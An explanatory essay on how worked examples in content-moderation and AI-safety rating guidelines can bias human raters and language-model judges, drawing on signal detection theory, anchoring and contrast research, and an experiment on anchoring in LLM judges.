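# How worked examples in rating guidelines shift safety judgments

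## What guideline examples do and when their influence is a bias

Content moderation and AI safety testing both depend on labels, which are judgments that a comment, image or model response is harmful or acceptable. The people and language models that make these judgments, called raters, mostly work from written guidelines. A guideline states a rule, and most guidelines also include a few cases with the correct label, often with the reasoning behind it. These cases are called guideline examples or worked examples.

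Rating guidelines include examples to explain the rule. But a rater who has just read three examples of extreme abuse may judge a merely nasty comment differently from a rater who has read three borderline ones, even though both read the same rule. Psychologists have long studied related effects, such as anchoring, in which a judgment moves towards a value considered beforehand, and contrast, in which it moves away from another case the person has seen. Whether such a shift is a fault in a safety label depends on how far the rule already determined the label.

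### From rule to label

*Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper from inside a large technology company, describes a typical arrangement for a policy against bullying and harassment. Labellers decide whether a post violates the written policy. The platform removes posts based on their labels, and engineers use the same labels to train a classifier, which selects posts for human review and automatically removes the most obvious violations. For a subset of posts, a policy expert makes a second judgment, which the company treats as the truth. When several raters label the same item, the usual practice is to combine their answers into one, often by majority vote.

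OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier never has access to the policy. Developers give it thousands of texts labelled safe or unsafe, and it infers the line between them from what the texts in each group have in common. If the guideline examples shifted where raters drew that line, the classifier learns the shifted line and has no policy text to check it against.

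The newer kind of tool is a judge, a language model that takes the policy as part of its prompt and classifies content under it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer can change the policy without retraining the model. Human labels still matter, since OpenAI trained the internal tool behind this model by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments. But guideline examples can now also influence the judge directly, through the prompt. A tutorial on the model, *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, recommends a policy prompt with instructions, definitions, criteria and then four to six short examples from near the boundary, each labelled 0 or 1. It suggests about 400 to 600 tokens for the whole policy (a token is a word or part of one), so the examples can easily make up a large share of the guidance the judge receives.

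A label of "violating" doesn't show whether the rater reasoned from the rule or noticed that the item resembled an example. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, point out that raters in the standard process report only an item's class and never the part of the guideline that led to it, so nobody can check whether they applied the guideline or a private criterion. Their remedy is to have raters select the clause that fits the item, then use a fixed table to convert clauses into labels.

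### Kinds of example

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, is structured like a moderation policy, though it covers model responses instead of comments. It states principles in prose, followed by short cases with verdicts. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company keeps the examples few, usually pairs a compliant response with a non-compliant one, and often chooses a hard request near a decision boundary.

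In one guideline example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response supplies the plan and mentions that the industry is heavily regulated. The non-compliant response starts by asking the user ethical questions. The example illustrates a section about assuming best intentions. It shows that lecturing the user before helping counts as a failure, even for a product as harmful as tobacco, which a reader could not learn from the section's heading alone. The example doesn't settle how to rate a response that gives the full plan and closes with one sentence about public health, which would fall somewhere between the two.

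Not every example in the document has worked that way. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a long review of the 2025 version, objects that in many of them every consideration supports the correct answer, so the reader does not learn where the line should be.

An invented case makes it easier to compare the options. A video site has this rule:

*Remove comments that humiliate a person. A comment humiliates a person if it ridicules their body, their intelligence or a misfortune of theirs. Criticism of what someone has done or made may stay, however harsh.*

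The comments below appear under a video of an amateur singer. Severity is how harmful a typical rater finds the comment, on a scale from 0 to 10. The numbers are assumed.

| Severity | Comment | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Lovely song, thank you." | acceptable |
| 2 | "A little flat in the second verse." | acceptable |
| 5.5 | "The worst singing I have ever heard, every single note." | acceptable |
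| 6.2 | "Whoever told you that you could sing owes you an apology." | open |
| 7 | A joke about the singer's weight | violating |
| 9 | A comment that laughs at the singer's divorce and tags the former wife | violating |
| 10 | A call to spread a clip of the singer crying so that everyone can laugh | violating |

The thank-you and the call to spread the clip would make prototypical examples because each is typical of its label, and few people need the guideline to judge them correctly. The harsh review at 5.5 and the joke at 7 would make boundary examples, which an author chooses because they lie close to the line.

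A contrast pair consists of two nearly identical cases with opposite labels. For example, "your singing is a joke" is allowed, but "your face is a joke" must be removed. Only one word differs, so the reader can see which feature determines the label. The tobacco example is close to a contrast pair because the request stays the same and only the response changes.

Scale anchors are descriptions or examples attached to points on a numeric rating scale. Microsoft's *Harm categories*, the documentation for a commercial moderation service, rates the severity of text from 0 to 7 and gives a description and a sample sentence at each level for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The sample sentence at level 0 for hate is a remark about disliking cats. The descriptions and sample sentences do not always match. At level 2, the general description covers favourable statements about identity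 groups, while the sample sentence plainly declares hatred for the person addressed. A reader who relies on the sentence will understand level 2 differently from one who relies on the description. Someone else must also decide the lowest score at which a comment has to be removed, because scale anchors do not set it.

### The threshold model

Signal detection theory gives a compact account of how severity turns into a label. Psychologists developed it in the 1940s and 1950s, and researchers have since applied it to radar operators, medical diagnosis and policing. A rater who meets a comment of severity *s* forms an impression of it, the perceived severity, which equals *s* plus some noise from haste, mood or a misread word. If the impression exceeds a threshold *t*, the rater flags the comment. As *Fairness On The Ground* stresses, this is a model of behaviour, and nobody expects raters to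 be able to report their threshold as a number. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the chance of a flag is

P(flag) = Φ((*s* − *t*) / σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*.

Suppose the site sends raters only comments that users have reported, and that perceived severity among these is normally distributed with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 6 is then 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the flag rate, the share of items that raters label as violating, is 1 − Φ(1.0), or 15.9%. If the threshold rises by half a point on the ten-point scale, to 6.5, it is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the flag rate drops to 1 − Φ(1.25), or 10.6%. Out of 10,000 comments, raters now flag about 1,060 instead of 1,590, a third fewer, even though the comments and the rule are the same.

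The flag rate can also change when the threshold stays the same. If raters become careless and their impressions pick up additional noise with a standard deviation of one point, the flag rate rises to 18.6% with the threshold still at 6. This happens because mild comments far outnumber severe ones, and the noise pushes more of them over the threshold.

To separate the two explanations one needs the correct labels. *Fairness On The Ground* takes them from the experts and models perceived severity as two bell curves of equal width, one for benign posts and one for violating posts. The benign curve has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The violating curve has its centre at *d*′, so *d*′ measures how well the rater tells the two kinds of post apart. The rate of false alarms is then 1 − Φ(*t*) and the rate of misses is Φ(*t* − *d*′). An analyst who has both error rates can work back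 to *t* and *d*′. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, measure the threshold from the midpoint between the curves and write it as *c*, which comes to *t* − *d*′/2. Three invented groups of raters show the difference:

| | *d*′ | *t* | *c* | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Higher threshold | 2.0 | 1.25 | +0.25 | 10.6% | 22.7% |
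| Poorer discrimination | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 22.7% | 22.7% |

When raters apply a higher threshold for removing comments, they remove fewer acceptable comments but leave up more violations. If they instead become worse at telling the two apart, both errors increase.

Accuracy alone can hide a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. Dong and colleagues compared two language models on a test of when to call an outside tool. Their balanced accuracies were almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.64, but one model rarely called the tool, while the other called it on most of the examples, and many of those calls were wrong. A guideline could similarly change where raters draw the line without changing their overall accuracy.

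The signal detection model requires a threshold that can move while sensitivity stays the same, and language models seem to behave roughly this way. Dong and colleagues shifted the threshold by adding a direction to a model's internal activations. They also trained models on the answers of their own shifted copies, which moved the threshold without a significant change in sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar pattern for manipulations of response bias. In the 14 comparisons where no condition had reached a ceiling or floor, the threshold moved reliably every time, while sensitivity (*d*′) did so in only three. The separation is not perfect, since *d*′ changed by 0.14 on average over all 72 comparisons, in no consistent direction. The paper attributes the threshold to the model together with its prompt, which is where a judge's guideline examples go. However, neither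 study varied guideline examples, so they establish only that the threshold can move.

Human raters have different thresholds even before they read any guidelines. *Defining and Detecting Toxicity on Social Media* (2021) traces part of this variation to culture and personal experience.

The weakest assumption is probably that texts can be placed on a single scale. It is tolerable for a narrow rule about humiliation but much less so for "harmful content" in general. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, had a language model score texts from 0 to 10 on six features, including offensive wording, approval of harm and practical detail. They then set thresholds on those scores to derive labels for three separate rules. Under the rule about offensive wording, four other models caught 83% to 94% of the violating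 texts in a large comment dataset but labelled only 57% to 63% of all texts correctly. A threshold set too low could explain those figures, but a shift along one scale does not explain why the models often gave the same answer under the rules about harmful intent and practical instructions when the two called for different labels. The models were relying on the wrong features, and examples might have this effect too, by changing which features a rater looks at.

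A smaller limitation, which *Fairness On The Ground* notes, is that two bell curves cannot represent a mix of clearly violating, clearly benign and truly ambiguous posts, so estimates of the threshold will be off for such a mix.

### When a shift is a bias

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, which a platform needs to enforce a policy, raters all apply the same rule, and a disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guideline or that the guideline has a gap. Researchers who want to know what people find hateful need descriptive labelling, in which raters report their own view and a disagreement may simply reflect differences in what people think.

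For prescriptive labelling, suppose two comparable groups of raters apply the same rule, one with guideline examples A and the other with guideline examples B. Both sets are correctly labelled, meaning that no label in either set contradicts the rule. We can then compare the share of raters in each group who label a given item as violating.

- If the rule settles the item, any difference between the two shares beyond chance is a bias.
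- If the rule leaves the item open, the examples are helping to make the rule, and the difference is specification, whether or not anybody intended it.

The label of a settled item was fixed before anyone picked an example, so it should not depend on which correct examples the author picked. An open item has no correct label yet, so the examples cannot lead raters away from one.

The definition covers more than moved thresholds. If set B merely makes raters more attentive, their labels on settled items will also differ from those of group A, and the definition counts this difference as bias. The bias then lies with set A, whose raters make more errors. Comparing the two groups won't reveal a bias that shifts both equally in the same direction. Detecting it requires checking their labels on settled items against the correct ones.

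The comment at 6.2, "Whoever told you that you could sing owes you an apology," might be criticism of a performance phrased as a joke, or it might ridicule the singer's intelligence by presenting them as a fool with no idea how they sound. The wording of the rule fits both readings. Suppose that set A leaves raters with a threshold of 6 and set B with a threshold of 6.5, and that the noise has a standard deviation of one point. Then 58% of raters flag the comment with set A and 38% with set B, so a majority vote will tend to flag it only with set A.

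This is specification, because the site now has a policy on jokes about people's faith in their own talent. If the policy team never discussed the matter, whoever chose the examples set that policy, probably without noticing.

The same half point also affects comments that the rule does settle. The harsh review at 5.5 may stay because it criticizes a performance, yet 31% of raters flag it with set A and 16% with set B. The joke about the singer's weight must be removed, but the share of raters who flag it falls from 84% with set A to 69% with set B. Both differences are bias. With set B, raters make fewer errors on the review but more on the joke, so neither set is neutral. An overall change in the flag rate therefore mixes bias with specification, and an analyst can separate the two only after sorting the items into those the rule settles and those it leaves open.

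In descriptive labelling the sorting is unnecessary. If the question is "Do you find this comment humiliating?", the standard for every item is the rater's own view, so any move away from that view is a bias. If a rater would have said no to the comment at 6.2 but says yes after reading the examples, the researcher gets a worse measurement, even if the examples were sensible. An example with a "correct" label is odd in such a guideline, because it implies that the question has a right answer.

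Many datasets fit neither description. Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset creators have mostly not addressed rater subjectivity, and that the resulting labels neither capture a range of views nor encode one rule. Someone must decide what such labels are for before anyone can say whether an effect of the examples is a bias.

### Does a rule settle anything without examples?

The definition depends heavily on the word "settles", and a sceptic could object that no rule settles anything by itself. Ridicule can't be measured, and people learn what counts as ridicule from cases, so examples influence every verdict. On this view, all influence of examples is specification, and example bias does not exist.

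This view has some support. Röttger and colleagues accept that guideline writers can only approximate the ideal of a clear judgment on every possible item. In their experiment, raters given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their personal opinions. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs rulings to supplement it.

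But that isn't enough to support the objection. Raters have seen years of cases before they read a guideline, including many of the same ones. Although they once needed examples to learn the word "ridicule", it doesn't follow that they need these particular examples now, or that the choice between set A and set B should change how they judge the joke about the singer's weight.

In practical terms, a rule settles an item if competent readers who know the rule and its purpose give the item the same label on reflection and regard the other label as a mistake, even though they have seen different example sets or none. The thank-you at 0 and the weight joke would pass this test, but the comment about the apology would presumably fail. Agreement comes in degrees, so whoever runs the test has to choose a cut-off and should state it.

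The sceptical view also implies that no guideline example could be labelled wrongly, because rules would settle nothing. An editor who found the weight joke listed as acceptable would have nothing to correct. People who write policies do not work as if that were true. Outside organisations helped to refine the edge cases when OpenAI prepared the prompts it released with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), and calling some cases edge cases makes little sense unless others are clear.

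A more serious worry is that the competent readers may agree because they all learned the policy from the same examples, which is the influence the test is supposed to detect. The expert labels in *Fairness On The Ground* are open to this doubt, since the experts must have learned the policy from something. The test therefore calls for readers who have seen different sets of examples or none. If a company has only ever used one set, and all its experts trained on it, the company does not yet know which of its items the rule settles.

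## How a number seen first pulls a judgment

Anchoring is the best-documented way that something seen beforehand shifts a judgment, although most experiments on it use irrelevant numbers instead of examples. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the classic experiment, in which participants watched a wheel of fortune being spun to get a number between 0 and 100. They first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than this number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

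Most later studies kept the two steps, a comparison question followed by an estimate. *Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000), a review of this research, uses "anchor" mainly for numbers that are salient but uninformative. A number from a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any influence it has on the estimate is a bias.

### The anchoring index

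The anchoring index measures how far estimates move relative to the distance between the anchors:

index = (mean estimate after the high anchor − mean estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Calculated with medians instead of means, the index for the wheel of fortune is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36.

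The index does not show which of the two anchors had the effect. Finding out requires a group without an anchor, which Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz (2015) included in their experiments in *What have I just done?*. Students climbed 23 stairs, were asked whether they had climbed more or less than either 11 or 35, and then estimated the number. The mean estimates were 19.9 with the low anchor and 28.0 with the high one, an index of 0.34. Students who got no anchor gave a mean estimate of 23.2, so each anchor seems to have pulled estimates toward it, although the effect of the low one just missed statistical significance. In another experiment, people who had just solved 22 arithmetic problems estimated how many they had got right, after anchors of 11 or 33. The index was higher, at 0.58, but the mean estimate was about the same without an anchor (15.9) as with the low one (16.5), so the high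 anchor accounted for the whole effect.

### Three explanations

Psychologists still disagree about why anchoring happens. Suppose a rater has to score the severity of the harsh review from the singing video, "The worst singing I have ever heard, every single note". A typical rater would give it 5.5, but this rater first has to say whether its severity is above or below 9, a number chosen by spinning a wheel.

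According to the theory of insufficient adjustment, the rater starts at 9 and moves down until a score seems acceptable. A rater who finds any score from 4.5 to 6.5 plausible will stop at 6.5, but would have stopped at 4.5 if they had started at 1. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) credits Epley and Gilovich with the leading version, in which adjusting takes effort. If so, raters who are in a hurry or don't care should end up closer to the anchor.

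In Strack and Mussweiler's theory of selective accessibility, the anchor takes effect earlier, when the rater answers the comparison question. The rater thinks of reasons the comment might be a 9, such as that "every single note" is relentless and the singer is an amateur. When the rater then picks a score, these reasons come to mind more easily than the fact that the comment only criticizes a performance. The theory predicts that an anchor works only if the thoughts it brings up are relevant to the final question, and that thinking of reasons against the anchor weakens its effect.

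In Frederick and Mochon's theory of scale distortion, a number seen first changes how the rater uses the scale but not their impression of the comment. After the rater sees a 9, a 5 seems smaller, so they give a 6 to express the same impression. The effect should depend little on what the 9 referred to. It should occur only on the scale where the 9 appeared, and other numbers on that scale should soon override it.

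In the threshold model, only selective accessibility makes the comment seem more severe to the rater, so it could also change a direct decision to keep or remove the comment. Scale distortion changes only how the rater uses the numbers. It wouldn't change a decision made without a score, but it would still change the flag rate on a site that removes everything scored 6 or higher. Insufficient adjustment falls somewhere between the two, because the rater finds the same range of scores plausible but gives a score from one end of it.

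Insufficient adjustment has the weakest support. Chapman and Johnson's review describes an experiment in which Jacowitz and Kahneman set anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of estimates from people who had seen no anchor. In a new group, far more than 15% said that the true value lay beyond the anchor, so the anchor had already shifted their answers to the comparison question before they had any estimate to adjust. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four studies with 898 participants and could not confirm the model's prediction that less time draws estimates closer to the anchor. They recommend discarding the model's current version, though they think other adjustment models are worth developing.

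Selective accessibility has more direct evidence. In one experiment that Chapman and Johnson review, people who had to say whether the average annual temperature in Germany is above or below 20°C then recognized words such as "hot" and "sun" faster, whereas people who got 5°C were faster with "cold" and "snow". In another, numbers given as the width of the Brandenburg Gate affected estimates of its height much less than numbers given as its height, although all of them were in metres. In *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (1999), Chapman and Johnson report their own experiments, in which they weakened anchoring by asking participants to think of ways the item differed from the anchor. Asking for similarities had no effect, presumably because people think of those anyway. The theory is still uncertain, since Röseler and colleagues cite failures to replicate one of its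 key results.

The best evidence for scale distortion is that an anchor shifts estimates of a camera's price about equally whether people first compare the anchor with the price of the camera or with the price of a GPS device. But Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, found that anchoring persists after people consider many other numbers on the same scale. A device like a slot machine gave each of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower, a random number from 1 to 1,000. The 512 participants first said whether each object's size in metres was above or below its number, and estimated the sizes only after finishing all 13 comparisons, so twelve other questions about metres came between each anchor and its estimate. Estimates still differed by about 234 metres between the lowest and highest possible anchors, an anchoring index of 0.23. The previous object's anchor changed estimates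 by only about 18 metres, which could be chance. Bahník concludes that scale distortion is not the main cause and that selective accessibility easily explains the results, although participants may also have remembered their anchors and adjusted from them.

Anchors that change beliefs should sometimes change decisions too, but there is less evidence that they do. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found large anchoring effects on doctors' judgments, but no difference between the treatments doctors chose after a high anchor and after a low one. The anchors may have affected only the numbers the doctors gave, or changed their beliefs too little to change a decision. In two of the studies by Röseler and colleagues, participants answered on a visual scale or by choosing between two options, and the anchoring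 effect disappeared. Most safety labels are choices between two options, so studies of numerical estimates may overstate how much an anchor would affect them.

### How well the effect replicates

Few findings in psychology replicate as well as anchoring does for numerical estimates. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, including the population of Chicago and the height of Mount Everest, in 36 samples totaling 6,344 participants. The effect was statistically significant for every question in every sample. The difference between the groups shown high and low numbers ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 in the original study, though the original figure averages 15 questions in a different design. A meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, puts the typical difference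 at 0.83 standard deviations and finds that it remains large after a correction for publication bias.

The evidence is much weaker for "basic" anchoring, in which people see a number but nobody asks them to compare it with the answer. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) reported that basic anchoring occurs if people pay enough attention to the number. In one experiment, five pages of calculations with large numbers raised later estimates of how common cancer is, but one page did not. Bahník notes that studies of this kind tend not to replicate, citing Brewer and Chapman (2002) and *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), among others. The meta-analysis also finds reduced effects, or none, for numbers people come across incidentally.

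The comparison question may not be essential. In the 2014 replication, Klein and colleagues left it out and just gave participants the anchoring information before the estimate, and the effects were very large. The effect seems to depend on the number referring to the quantity people are about to judge.

Findings on whether expertise protects people from anchoring are mixed. In the research Cheek and colleagues review, Germans were more susceptible to anchors for prices in euros than in marks before the country switched to the euro, but several months afterward they were more susceptible in marks. Americans and Indians were each less susceptible on questions about their own country than on questions about the other. But knowing about German cars did not protect people who estimated car prices, and estate agents, judges and doctors have all shown anchoring in their own fields. Experienced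 moderators may be harder to influence on familiar kinds of content, but it isn't safe to assume they are immune.

### From random numbers to guideline examples

A guideline example is relevant and the rater is supposed to use it, whereas a participant in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment should have ignored the 65 on the wheel. Chapman and Johnson prefer uninformative anchors partly because participants may reasonably assume that an experimenter would not mention a number without a reason, and raters are right to assume this about guideline examples.

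To show that informative material biases judgment, a study must compare conditions that have the same correct answer. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another group the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order (the correct answer is 40,320). Every number was relevant, but since the order cannot change the product, the students must have given the first few numbers too much weight. Guideline examples can be tested this way on items that the rule settles, because the correct rating stays the same whichever examples raters see.

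Another difference is that a guideline example is about a different item from the one the rater is judging. The anchors with large and reliable effects referred to the same thing that people then judged, and in Bahník's experiment a number attached to a neighbouring object hardly affected the judgment. The result with the camera and the GPS device is a counterexample, but there both the anchor and the answer were prices. An example labelled "violating" gives the rater no number. Chapman and Johnson found that anchors in dollars shifted valuations in dollars, but not valuations in years of life expectancy.

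An index of 0.36 therefore can't be used to predict how far guideline examples will move a threshold. The direction is uncertain too, because a very severe example can also make a nasty comment look milder, which is a contrast effect rather than anchoring. Numbered scale anchors, such as the levels in Microsoft's documentation, are closer to the classic procedure, though their sample sentences are also different items from the comment being judged. The closest match in moderation is a score from an earlier reviewer or a classifier, shown beside the comment to be judged.

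Raters are probably as bad at resisting anchors as the people in these studies were. According to Chapman and Johnson's review, most participants in one study denied that the anchor had influenced them, although it had. Warnings did not reduce anchoring in two studies, and rewards for accuracy did not reduce it in three. A fourth study offered rewards and also made participants' accuracy public, but the reduction it found may have been due to chance. So a rater's assurance that the examples made no difference is weak evidence. Asking raters for reasons against the first label that comes to mind seems more promising, since a similar prompt weakened anchoring in the 1999 experiments.

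Selective accessibility may also apply to worked examples. A rater who compares a comment with an example of humiliation may notice their similarities and overlook their differences. The experiments on numbers make this plausible but did not test it.

### An earlier score in a judge's prompt

Language model judges often do see an earlier verdict on the item in front of them, for instance when a system sends a rejected answer back for revision and keeps the old score in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested what such a score does when it is irrelevant. They took 20 answers of moderate to good quality, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight models scored each answer from 0 to 5, where 4 was the lowest score for acceptance. The text of the answers never changed, but the prompt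 came in three versions:

- The baseline prompt contained only the task, the answer and the scoring criteria.
- The framing prompt added that the answer was a revision.
- The anchored prompt added an attempt number and a "prior score" as well, which the researchers drew at random from 0 to 3.99.

The judges were not told that the score was random. The experiment used four settings for the randomness in the models' output and 100 calls for each combination, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations. Of these, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table shows how the anchored prompt changed the results relative to the baseline. Cohen's *d* is the change in the score divided by its standard deviation, and the last column gives the change in the share of answers that reached 4.

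| Judge | Change in mean score | Cohen's *d* | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

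The 95% interval for the change in the mean score lies below zero for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B. The increases in acceptance for the two larger Llama models could be due to chance. None of the eight judges is among the strongest models available now, so the sizes of these effects may differ for newer models.

Comparing the baseline and framing prompts shows the effect of calling the answer a revision, and comparing the framing and anchored prompts shows the effect of the additional information. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave a mean score of 5.00 with the baseline prompt, 4.80 with the framing prompt and 4.36 with the anchored prompt. Framing accounts for 0.20 of the drop and the additional information for 0.44. The anchored prompt also contains an attempt number, so the design does not fully isolate the effect of the score. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that isolating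 it would take a matching prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score.

It is also doubtful whether this is anchoring in the usual sense. On the same creative writing task, prior scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.9 all had nearly the same effect, so an anchoring index computed from any two of them would be close to zero despite the large drop from the baseline. The judge may have treated the metadata as a sign that someone had already rejected the answer, which would be reasonable for a judge that has no information that the score is random. All the prior scores were below the acceptance threshold, so the experiment did not test whether a score above it would have raised the ratings.

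On a summarization task, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 points for each additional point in the prior score. An instruction to disregard the metadata reduced this slope to about zero, but the score was still 0.46 points below the baseline, compared with 0.43 without the instruction. Comparing only high and low prior scores would therefore have made the instruction look effective. Asking the model to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring increased the drop to 0.63 points.

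The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages from a compliance system, which human reviewers had sorted into compliant, drifting and prohibited. The metadata contained an earlier label instead of a score. For 222 messages that an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 found the correct label 21.6% of the time with the baseline prompt and 23.0% with the framing prompt, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label. For the other 219 messages, the researchers inserted a wrong label at random, and accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages it had labelled correctly without the metadata, GPT-4.1 changed 17 to the wrong label in the prompt.

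On those 219 messages, the instruction to disregard the metadata did help. Accuracy was 74.4% both with and without the wrong label, with a margin of error of about five points. Because the same instruction had failed on the numerical scores, Kapetanovic and colleagues do not recommend it in general and advise leaving irrelevant metadata out of the prompt wherever the workflow allows.

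## How other cases change the judgment of a case

Psychologists find that seeing one case can shift people's judgment of the next in either direction. A nasty comment can seem milder after a vicious one, which is called the contrast effect. It can also seem worse because the judgment moves towards the vicious one, which is called assimilation.

### What decides the direction

In the inclusion/exclusion model of the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless, the direction of the shift depends on whether people treat the other case as part of what they are judging. Suppose a moderator on the video site has just read the severity-9 comment that laughs at the singer's divorce. If the moderator then rates how hostile the whole comment section is, the divorce comment counts as part of the section and makes it look worse. If the moderator instead rates the harsh review, which has a severity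 of 5.5, the divorce comment is not part of the review, so it becomes a standard of comparison and makes the review look mild.

Raters who see a comment as the same kind of case as a guideline example will tend to judge it like the example, while those who notice how the two differ will judge it more leniently. Extreme examples seem more likely to produce this contrast, because they differ visibly from most of the comments a rater sees. Contrast can also arise when people realise that a case is influencing them and try to correct for it.

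Brewer and Chapman (2003), in *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards*, found that to change a judgment, the other cases must also be fresh in mind and relevant to the question. In their experiment, 291 students rated eight hazards, such as catching the flu or spraining an ankle, either for how likely they were or for how much the student could control them. The students had first rated two or eight other hazards that were all high or all low in either likelihood (such as sneezing twice in one day for high and frostbite for low) or controllability.

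Students who started with eight high hazards rated the next hazard 0.69 standard deviations lower than students who started with eight low ones. This contrast appeared only when students answered the same question in both sets of ratings. Starting with only two hazards did not produce it, and it had disappeared by the second of the eight hazards that followed.

The contrast lasted longer in an older experiment that Brewer and Chapman describe. Marsh and Parducci (1978) asked people to rate the morality of 27 actions mixed with 29 others. The 27 actions got better ratings when the others were immoral than when the others were highly moral. The extreme cases appeared throughout the task, which may be why their effect did not fade.

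Raters who read a few examples once and then label hundreds of comments are more like Brewer and Chapman's students, so any contrast may fade quickly. But the examples are present for every comment when a rater keeps the guideline open or a judge receives them in every prompt.

### Range-frequency theory

In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a formula that predicts how large a contrast will be. His range-frequency theory assumes that people judge a case by its position among the cases they have in mind:

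judgment = *w* × range position + (1 − *w*) × rank position

A case's range position is its distance from the lowest case, divided by the distance between the lowest and highest cases. Its rank position is the share of the other cases that lie below it. The weight *w* is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a moderator has five comments in mind, with severities of 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The moderator gives range position and rank position equal weight (*w* = 0.5) and flags every comment with a judgment above 0.6. The comment at 4 has a range position of 4/6, or 0.67. Three of the four other comments are milder, so its rank position is 3/4, or 0.75. Its judgment is the average of the two, 0.71, so the moderator flags it.

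The guideline now includes another example, with a severity of 10. This lowers the range position of the comment at severity 4 to 4/10 and its rank position to 3/5. Its judgment is now 0.50, so the moderator lets it stay.

| Severity | Judgment before | Judgment with an example at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
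| 10 | – | 1.00 |

By interpolation between the comments, the threshold has risen from a severity of about 3.5 to 5. If the new example had instead been a boundary case, with a severity of 3.5, the range would have stayed the same, and the judgment of the comment at 4 would have risen only slightly, to 0.73.

The theory describes people who rate all the cases. It also applies to an example that raters only read, if they count it among the cases they are comparing, place it on the same dimension and still have it in mind when they judge. None of these conditions is certain to hold for an example in a guideline. The students in Brewer and Chapman's study had rated the earlier hazards themselves, but the effect was still brief.

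If raters keep the example in mind, it affects rank less as they see more comments, but it still affects range just as much. Suppose they have seen so many comments that the comment at 4 keeps its rank position of 0.75 despite the example. Its lower range position alone still brings its judgment down to 0.575, just below the cut-off. A single extreme example could therefore have a lasting effect, and Mittal and colleagues tested for this in language model judges.

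The formula also doesn't include the example's label. Someone who reads a guideline example learns how the policy treats that case, and models of category learning cover this kind of learning.

### When violations become rare

Because rank depends on how common severe cases are, a threshold may move even if nobody changes the guideline. Suppose three harmless comments, at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, join the original five. The comment at 3 now outranks five of the seven others, so its judgment rises from 0.50 to 0.61 and the moderator flags it.

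Levari, Gilbert and colleagues observed shifts in this direction in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). They showed people dots ranging from blue to purple, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. People also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and innocuous requests as unethical when unethical requests became rare. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned participants about it or instructed and paid them to resist it.

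Levari connects this result to Parducci's range-frequency theory in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022). *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* (2025) reports two experiments that replicated the colour shift. Both range-frequency theory and a rival theory about how people set their criterion could predict the shift's size and time course. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found that people's concept of mental illness also widened when clear symptoms became rarer, but only slightly.

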